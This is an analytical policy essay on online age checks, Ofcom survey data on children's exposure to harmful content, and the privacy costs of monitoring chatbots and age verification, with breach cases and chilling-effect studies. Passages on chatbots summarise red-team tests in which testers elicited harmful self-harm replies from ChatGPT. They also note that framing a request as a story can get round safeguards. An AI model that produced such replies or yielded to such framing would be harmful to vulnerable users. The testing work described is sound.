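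Britain is planning a similar ban and has a similar problem. In Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 90% of 8- to 12-year-olds said they used at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more, though some of those on YouTube may have had accounts supervised by their parents. Ofcom has ruled out age prediction, one of the easier ways to enforce a ban. Its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) explains that this method, which it calls age inference, only works after a child has signed up and used the service for a while.

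### What children see on social media

Social media companies mostly use age checks to decide what a child sees, and the British results on this are disappointing. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, found no significant change in the proportion of children who came across harmful content during the first nine months of the duties. It is the first report in a series that the Online Safety Act requires at least every three years. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) points out that Ofcom measured how many children encountered such material, not how often each child did.

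The detailed figures from the first four months come from Ofcom's online panel survey of children aged 11 to 17. The questions on harmful content had 1,396 respondents before the duties began and 1,625 afterwards. The children had to recall the previous four weeks.

| What children aged 11 to 17 recalled | March–April 2025 | November–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one kind of harmful content from a list | 70% | 73% |
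| Pornography, or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying | 58% | 62% |
| Something inappropriate that upset, scared or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

With samples of this size, a difference of about three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The fall in upsetting content was larger, from 29% to 24%. Ofcom suggests that it may reflect a reduction in the worst material, although children could also have become more used to such material.

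The 73% figure is hard to change because a child counts after seeing just one thing on a long list, which includes unkind comments, deliberately spoiling someone's online game, and leaving people out of group chats. Children recalled nearly five types of harmful content on average, so a child who used to see five and now sees one would still count, even though that change might matter a good deal.

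The overall figures also combine platforms with opposite trends. Among children who had seen the most harmful kinds of content, the proportion who had seen it on YouTube fell from 32% to 25%, and on Facebook from 30% to 23%, but on TikTok it rose from 35% to 42%. The content may have moved between apps, or children may have changed which apps they use.

Age checks alone could not have kept all harmful content from children. The Act requires a platform to use highly effective age checks for the worst material only if the platform's own rules allow that material. A platform that bans pornography but removes it slowly can still show it to users it has identified as children. In the survey, children most often came across harmful content in their personal feeds, which 37% named before the duties began and 35% after. Software chooses what appears in those feeds, so changing them might protect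 children more than adding another age check.

Some platforms don't know their users' ages very well. Ofcom examined nine social media services. Four relied first on age inference, and Ofcom concluded that some of them may have missed large numbers of children. The other five checked age only when someone tried to reach adult material. All five offered facial age estimation, but four of them didn't require an estimated age above the legal age, which makes it easier for a 16- or 17-year-old to get through.

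### Whether the Act is too new or mistaken

Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, put the nine-month finding to four people who helped shape the Online Safety Act. She asked whether the Act could still achieve its aims or needed "fundamental reform".

Sir Jeremy Wright, who was the minister responsible when the government published its 2019 proposals, thought the Act's structure was sound. He argued that harms to children keep multiplying, so an apparent lack of improvement may mean the law is keeping pace. He also thought the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Lorna Woods said it was hard to judge the law because the codes had arrived late and enforcement had barely begun. Starting again would give companies a reason to stop complying with the present rules while they waited for new ones. Damian Collins blamed Ofcom's narrow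 interpretation of its powers.

These explanations are plausible, but each makes the Act harder to judge by the evidence. If harms are always multiplying, no flat survey result could count against it. Wright admitted to a sense of "parental responsibility" for the Act, and the others also had a part in it. A sceptic would say that companies have had years to prepare, that 69 million age checks are a large intervention, and that most children still see the same material as before. On that view, a general duty enforced through risk assessments and codes is the wrong tool. Parliament's new powers to keep under-16s off social media suggest that many politicians have lost some confidence in that approach.

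The evidence so far fits the claim that the duties are under-used somewhat better than it fits the sceptics' case. In May 2026, ten months after the duties began, Ofcom was still asking Meta, TikTok and YouTube for details of how they detect harmful content and keep it from children, according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said that pressure on the platforms had brought significant improvements, particularly against grooming. When Ofcom enforced the specific requirement for age checks on pornography sites, most companies it investigated changed what they did. But that requirement is a plain rule, so its success does little to show that the broader duty works. If children's exposure to harmful content on TikTok and similar services remains as high after Ofcom has made them change their feeds and moderation,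 the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

### Whether children suffer less harm

Less exposure to harmful content would not necessarily mean less harm. *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, a Press Association report (William, 2026), reported that Ofcom had found, in October, no significant change in the number of children "suffering harm", but the finding was about how many children encountered harmful content. Ofcom's evidence on harm itself came from children's own accounts of how the content affected their wellbeing. They still reported negative effects, and there was no new evidence that these had become more or less severe. The fall from 29% to 24% in upsetting experiences is the closest thing to a measured improvement, but it covers only children's immediate reactions, with no follow-up.

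More direct measures include sleep, school attendance, hospital admissions for self-harm, and suicides, but many things besides the internet affect each of them. Suicides among children are also rare enough that ordinary year-to-year variation could hide a real effect of the law or be mistaken for one. Britain's law also had a single start date, so its effects would be hard to separate from those of anything else that changed in the summer of 2025.

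Australia may produce better evidence. eSafety is working with Stanford University's Social Media Lab on an evaluation that follows children and their parents for at least two years. Repeated interviews with the same families can show whether a child who lost an account sleeps better or feels lonelier, which a count of closed accounts cannot. A comparison group will still be hard to find because the ban covers every Australian child. The best available comparison may be between children who left social media and those who stayed, but the two groups probably differed before the ban.

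### Chatbots

Children have taken up chatbots while these rules were still being written. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026) found that about 80% of children use chatbots, compared with about two-thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. According to Ofcom, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds in an earlier survey, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, had used AI for at least one activity, and 11% of those had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". That is about 6% of all children in the age group, or roughly half a million. The two surveys may have asked different questions, so the rise from 56% to about 80% is probably not all due to growth in use.

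The British age-check figures contain almost no information about these children. Ofcom left search services out of the figures because neither the Act nor the code requires them to use highly effective age checks. ChatGPT probably counts as a search service under British law.

Researchers have so far tested how chatbots answer people who appear to be teenagers. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ChatGPT 60 harmful prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, 20 times each. It judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. OpenAI later introduced age prediction and alerts to parents, but Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. The two groups used different methods, so comparing their results cannot show how much ChatGPT improved in between.

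Both tests are useful evidence about the product because anyone can repeat them after an update. They do not show how often real teenagers receive such replies, since testers deliberately try to elicit them. The protections work only for children whom the software recognises as children. ChatGPT's age prediction is the same general method that Ofcom doubts on social media, although Ofcom's doubts rest on data from other companies. A 15-year-old gets the adult version if ChatGPT mistakes them for an adult, or if they use another chatbot that has no teenage version.

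OpenAI could answer part of this question itself. It could test its age prediction on volunteers whose ages it knows and publish how many teenagers the software misses. It could also report how many of its teenage users wrote about self-harm before and after each new safeguard. A fall in that number might mean that teenagers were in less distress, or that they had learned which subjects would alert their parents.

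## What monitoring and age checks cost users

A teenager who learns which subjects can trigger an alert to her parents may stop writing about them. She then loses a place to talk about them, even if ChatGPT would never have sent an alert. This harm is hard to measure because the evidence would be conversations that never took place, while the theft of identity documents is much easier to document.

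### Stolen documents

In 2025 hackers got into the messaging service Discord's customer service records and tried to extort a ransom. Discord estimated in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the theft may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The users had sent these photographs in disputes about their age, so the leak mostly affected people trying to correct Discord's mistaken judgment that they were too young.

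The hackers claimed to have taken far more, over 2.1 million identity photographs, according to Proton, a company that sells privacy software. They wanted a ransom and so had a reason to exaggerate, while Discord has a reason to prefer a low estimate. Discord blamed 5CA, a contractor. 5CA denied that it had handled identity documents for Discord or that anyone had hacked its systems, but accepted that human error might have played a part.

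Discord then began inferring most adults' ages from how long they have had an account, their devices and their activity, according to *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026). Anyone whose age it cannot infer, or whom it takes for a minor, must scan their face, send an identity document to an outside firm or accept the restrictions meant for teenagers. Fewer people now have to send documents, but Discord analyses everyone's activity, and most of the documents still come from adults whose age the software got wrong.

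Persona was one outside firm that Discord tried. After files from the browser-side part of Persona's software appeared on the open internet, Discord said that only a few users had taken part in the test and that their information could have been stored for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). Such files show how a system works and need not contain anyone's documents. With a seven-day limit, a thief who breaks in would find a week of documents rather than years of them.

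A far larger theft came to light in September 2026, when a criminal marketplace offered scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The journalist Brian Krebs searched for the licences of friends and relatives, with their permission. All nine people whose licences he found had been travelling on or near the dates stamped on the images, and several had rented cars from Hertz (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Another man could think of only one place that had definitely scanned his licence that day, a cannabis shop in Las Vegas. The car rentals and the shop visit both pointed to IDScan, a firm that checks identity documents for businesses. IDScan confirmed that an intruder may have copied customer information, but it instructed search engines not to list the page carrying its notice, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*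 (Smalley, 2026).

The scans Krebs traced came from shop counters, so the breach is not direct evidence about online age checks. But it weakens EFF's contrast between websites and a bouncer who hands the card back, because these customers got their cards back too, and a supplier they had probably never heard of apparently kept the images. People cannot easily change their faces, and some of those in the database may be hiding from a violent former partner.

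AU10TIX, which checks identities for TikTok, Uber and X and also offers age checks, left administrators' login details online for more than a year, according to 404 Media. Hackers could have used those details to reach users' documents.

With anonymous proofs of age, Discord would not have held users' documents. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, objects that such proofs only move the target for attackers, because somebody still has to check a document before issuing the proof. The European Union's age-check app, for example, starts with a government identity document or similar credential. The risk depends on who does the checking. A bank or passport office already holds the person's details, so issuing a proof adds little risk. A new company that has to collect documents from millions of people creates the target Kolas describes.

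### Conversations in court

A court can also expose what users wrote or prevent them from erasing it. In spring 2025 a judge in the New York copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep consumers' ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including deleted chats, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The order ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI wrote in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it was still holding some data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. Only a small legal and security team could open that data. The order never covered the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities, or business customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to keep their data.

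OpenAI had itself proposed the sample of 20 million conversations that it later had to produce. It then asked to hand over only those matching search terms connected with the plaintiffs' work. The judges refused, since even unrelated chats might bear on OpenAI's defence. OpenAI cited an earlier case about secretly recorded telephone calls, but the district judge found the privacy interest weaker here because users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, according to National Law Review. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

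OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the 20 million chats, and a protective order restricts how the parties use them, so the harm to any one user has probably been small. But even with the names removed, a user's husband could still recognise the story.

The plaintiffs wanted the logs for a copyright claim, and OpenAI had tens of billions of them because it keeps conversations in the ordinary course of business, not because of a safety law. But safety duties can make a company keep conversations longer. Under California's three-year rule for parent alerts, for example, anyone who sues the company or the family during those three years can ask for the conversations. Software that checks messages without storing them does not create this risk.

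### Reading less after Snowden

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid speaking, reading or seeking help, even though these are lawful, because somebody may be watching. The best-known measurements compare behaviour before and after June 2013, when the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the American government was collecting. Researchers could make this comparison because the news broke suddenly.

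Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, chose 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related terms on a government watch list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million. After June 2013, average monthly views fell by about 527,000, or 19.5%.

A simple average can mislead if readership was already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted this model:

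views in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 if after June 2013, otherwise 0) + d × (months since June 2013)

The term b is the trend before the news, c is the sudden change when the news broke, and d is any lasting change in the trend. The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, gives the estimate of c as an immediate fall of more than 30% (*Recent research*, 2017). This can be larger than 19.5% because it measures the fall from the trend's level in June 2013, not from the average of all the earlier months.

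Penney could not find a true control group, because the news reached everyone, but he compared the articles with others that should have worried readers less. Views of articles about American security forces fell much less, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. This is the pattern we would expect from a chilling effect. But the Boston Marathon bombing had drawn attention to terrorism in April 2013, only two months before the disclosures, so part of the fall may reflect fading interest. The shift to phones is another complication, because Wikipedia's combined counts for desktop and mobile readers begin only in 2015, according to The Signpost.

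The effect on Google searches was smaller. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each one was. The Standard reported a 5% fall in sensitive searches, while one version of the paper reported a fall of roughly 10% for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, called claims that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" and noted that the change appeared only in the United States.

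Both studies observed what people did. When people describe how surveillance affects their behavior, they can overstate or understate the effect. In a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, 70.7% believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, but 89.1% said they had changed nothing online, according to Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*. They may have been telling the truth, or they may have been wary of the survey. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid his 48 topics if they knew the government was watching. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He treats this as a sign of avoidance, but the average is below the midpoint, so on balance these people did not expect to avoid the topics.

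These findings apply only loosely to chatbots. Wikipedia's readers were looking up public facts, and a government was watching them. Someone who confides in ChatGPT has more to hide and also more to gain by continuing, so the effect could be larger or smaller. OpenAI could find out by comparing how often users raised sensitive subjects before and after 26 August 2025, when it disclosed that it scanned conversations and might call the police. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 700 million that August to 800 million by October, but this does not show whether people still wrote the same things.

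### What people keep from chatbots

The closest evidence on chatbots comes from *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people already worried about it.

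Ten of the 21 users withheld or disguised details, or protected themselves in other ways. One woman asked the chatbot to tell her a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own troubles as if they were the character's. All ten said the precautions made them far more comfortable describing their feelings. The other eleven took no precautions. Some trusted the company, some thought resistance was pointless, and seven accepted that there might be harm but cared more about feeling better immediately.

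Users who are wary of monitoring may still write, but less truthfully, which makes the monitoring less accurate. A classifier processing a story about a suicidal character cannot easily distinguish a novelist from a person in distress who wants some distance from the subject, or from someone trying to get round the chatbot's safeguards.

The participants mostly feared leaks, employers and insurers, not a referral to the police. The interviews took place in August and September 2024, a year before OpenAI's disclosure, and relied on what people remembered and chose to admit. Seven participants wrongly believed that American medical privacy law protected their conversations. People who believe this are not holding back, but they may feel betrayed when they learn otherwise. Some have probably learned it from the disclosures of the past two years.

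A larger survey, of 300 American ChatGPT users, found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour (Tran et al., 2025, cited in Cheon et al.). Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. People can confide in a chatbot despite worrying about privacy, especially if they have nobody else to talk to.

### Suicidal thoughts and the fear of intervention

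There is better evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts from doctors and therapists because they fear what will happen next. Julie Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed 26 adults who had attempted suicide soon after reporting no thoughts of self-harm on a health service's routine questionnaire. Some said they had not been suicidal when they filled it in. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened to them. Participants said it was easier to be honest with staff who listened calmly.

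In a 2020 study, Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber questioned 66 therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% gave practical consequences outside therapy as a reason, usually being put in hospital against their will. This study was small, as was another that interviewed only people who had gone on to attempt suicide. Because both selected their participants so narrowly, neither can show how common concealment is, but they do show that it happens among people at real risk.

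A chatbot appeals to some of these people because it seems unable to act on what they say. One woman told Kwesi and colleagues that she felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it "isn't an actual person". ChatGPT would lose that advantage if she expected her messages to bring the police to her door.

This is one good reason for OpenAI's policy of not referring adults' self-harm cases to the police, but there are others. ChatGPT has far more suicidal users than any police force could visit, and a visit can end badly. About one in five people in the Washington Post's database of those shot dead by American police since 2015 showed signs of mental illness. A company can also offer a suicidal user a crisis line or contact a friend the user has chosen, whereas without the police it has few ways to protect someone a user threatens.

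Crisis lines sometimes send emergency services without the caller's consent, though the American 988 line says that under 2% of its calls involve emergency services. A chatbot could tell users this before giving them the number. About half of the clients in Blanchard and Farber's study said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were smaller or more under their control, so explaining clearly what triggers an alert might reduce concealment. No company has published its triggers in enough detail for users to know what would set off an alert.

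### Harmless people reported

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone copied the photographs to his Google account, where software designed to recognise new abuse images flagged them. Google closed the account and reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

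The San Francisco police obtained warrants for his data, including everything in his Google account, and an investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to reopen the account. He lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs, and his phone number, which Google also provided. Kashmir Hill, who reported the story in the New York Times in August 2022, found a second father, in Texas, who had a very similar experience.

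A person at Google should have caught this mistake, since the company says that staff review such images before reporting them. But a reviewer who sees the photograph without the nurse's request has little information to judge it by. Ofcom's new code recommends this kind of software for certain platforms, so British parents could face the same risk when they share a picture publicly. The two cases show that a mistake can still have effects after an investigation corrects it, but they are too few to establish an error rate. Google reported hundreds of thousands of items that year, some of which helped the authorities identify abused children.

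It is harder to say who was wrongly suspected when the evidence is words. The San Francisco user whom Anthropic reported over an alleged threat to its chief executive said he had been joking. The woman in Florida said she used AI like a diary. Either explanation may be true, but someone planning an attack would have reason to say the same, and a reviewer with only the text could not safely have assumed that it was true. The case for reporting them is that police can question them, which a reviewer cannot do. But users then have to answer to the police for words that no other person was meant to read.

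### Who bears more of the cost

About 21 million American citizens of voting age had no current driving licence in 2023, according to a University of Maryland survey, and about 2.6 million had no government photo identification. Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely than white Americans to lack a licence. A service that offers a face scan as an alternative to identification helps many of these people, if the software estimates their ages correctly.

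In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from faces. Their errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and varied with where people were born. The Guardian's analysis of Australia's trial of age checks suggested a similar pattern. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers usually have to show a document instead, and those without one may be unable to use the service as adults.

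Alerts to parents carry a particular risk for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers. In 2022 the Trevor Project, an American suicide prevention charity, surveyed nearly 34,000 LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24. Among those who had wanted mental health care and not received it, 45% cited concern about getting a parent's permission as a reason. The charity recruited respondents through social media advertisements, so they may not represent all LGBTQ youth, but many clearly had concerns they did not want to discuss at home.

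OpenAI's alerts do not let parents read the conversation, which gives the child some privacy. But a parent who receives one will ask what is wrong, and a boy whose distress is about being gay then has to lie or come out. California's exception for alerts that would put a child in danger depends on the provider knowing about the danger, and the child may never have mentioned his parents to the chatbot. It is not known how often chatbot alerts have revealed a teenager's sexuality, but in a 2022 Center for Democracy & Technology survey about school monitoring software, 29% of LGBTQ students said the software had led to them or someone they knew being outed.

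Adults with few alternatives also lose more if they stop confiding in a chatbot. A transgender woman told Kwesi and colleagues that she lived in a remote area with no friends and few therapists nearby, and that she had had some bad experiences. Someone with a trusted doctor and a close family would lose less by being careful about what she types.

### What users will accept

Many people accept some monitoring. Tran and colleagues showed participants invented situations in which someone shared chatbot data, and varied the details. Informed consent and the removal of identifying information made sharing more acceptable. Whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company made no significant difference. A police referral usually meets neither condition, since the user has agreed only by accepting the terms of service and the police need to know who wrote the message.

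In a 2025 Ipsos poll, about seven in ten Britons supported the new age checks, but far fewer said they would be willing to hand over identification for them. People in Britain completed tens of millions of checks that year, which suggests less reluctance, although many of them may have disliked the check but wanted the content it restricted.

Services that do little monitoring can also silence people. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of Americans said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed online, and 13% had stopped using a service for that reason. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) asked more than a thousand Americans how they would respond to hypothetical laws and kinds of surveillance. Government surveillance and personal legal threats deterred people most, but a law against online bullying seemed to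 make women more willing to share things.

This reply is strong for social media, where one user's abuse drives others away, but much weaker for a chatbot, because nobody else is in the conversation. A user might leave because the chatbot encouraged despair, but the company can fix that by changing the product.

Nine of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to notice when a conversation turned to mental health and then offer more privacy, such as a warning or the option of a temporary chat. One suggested a "support mode" because "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN". Detecting these conversations would require much the same classifier as the one that now sends conversations to reviewers.
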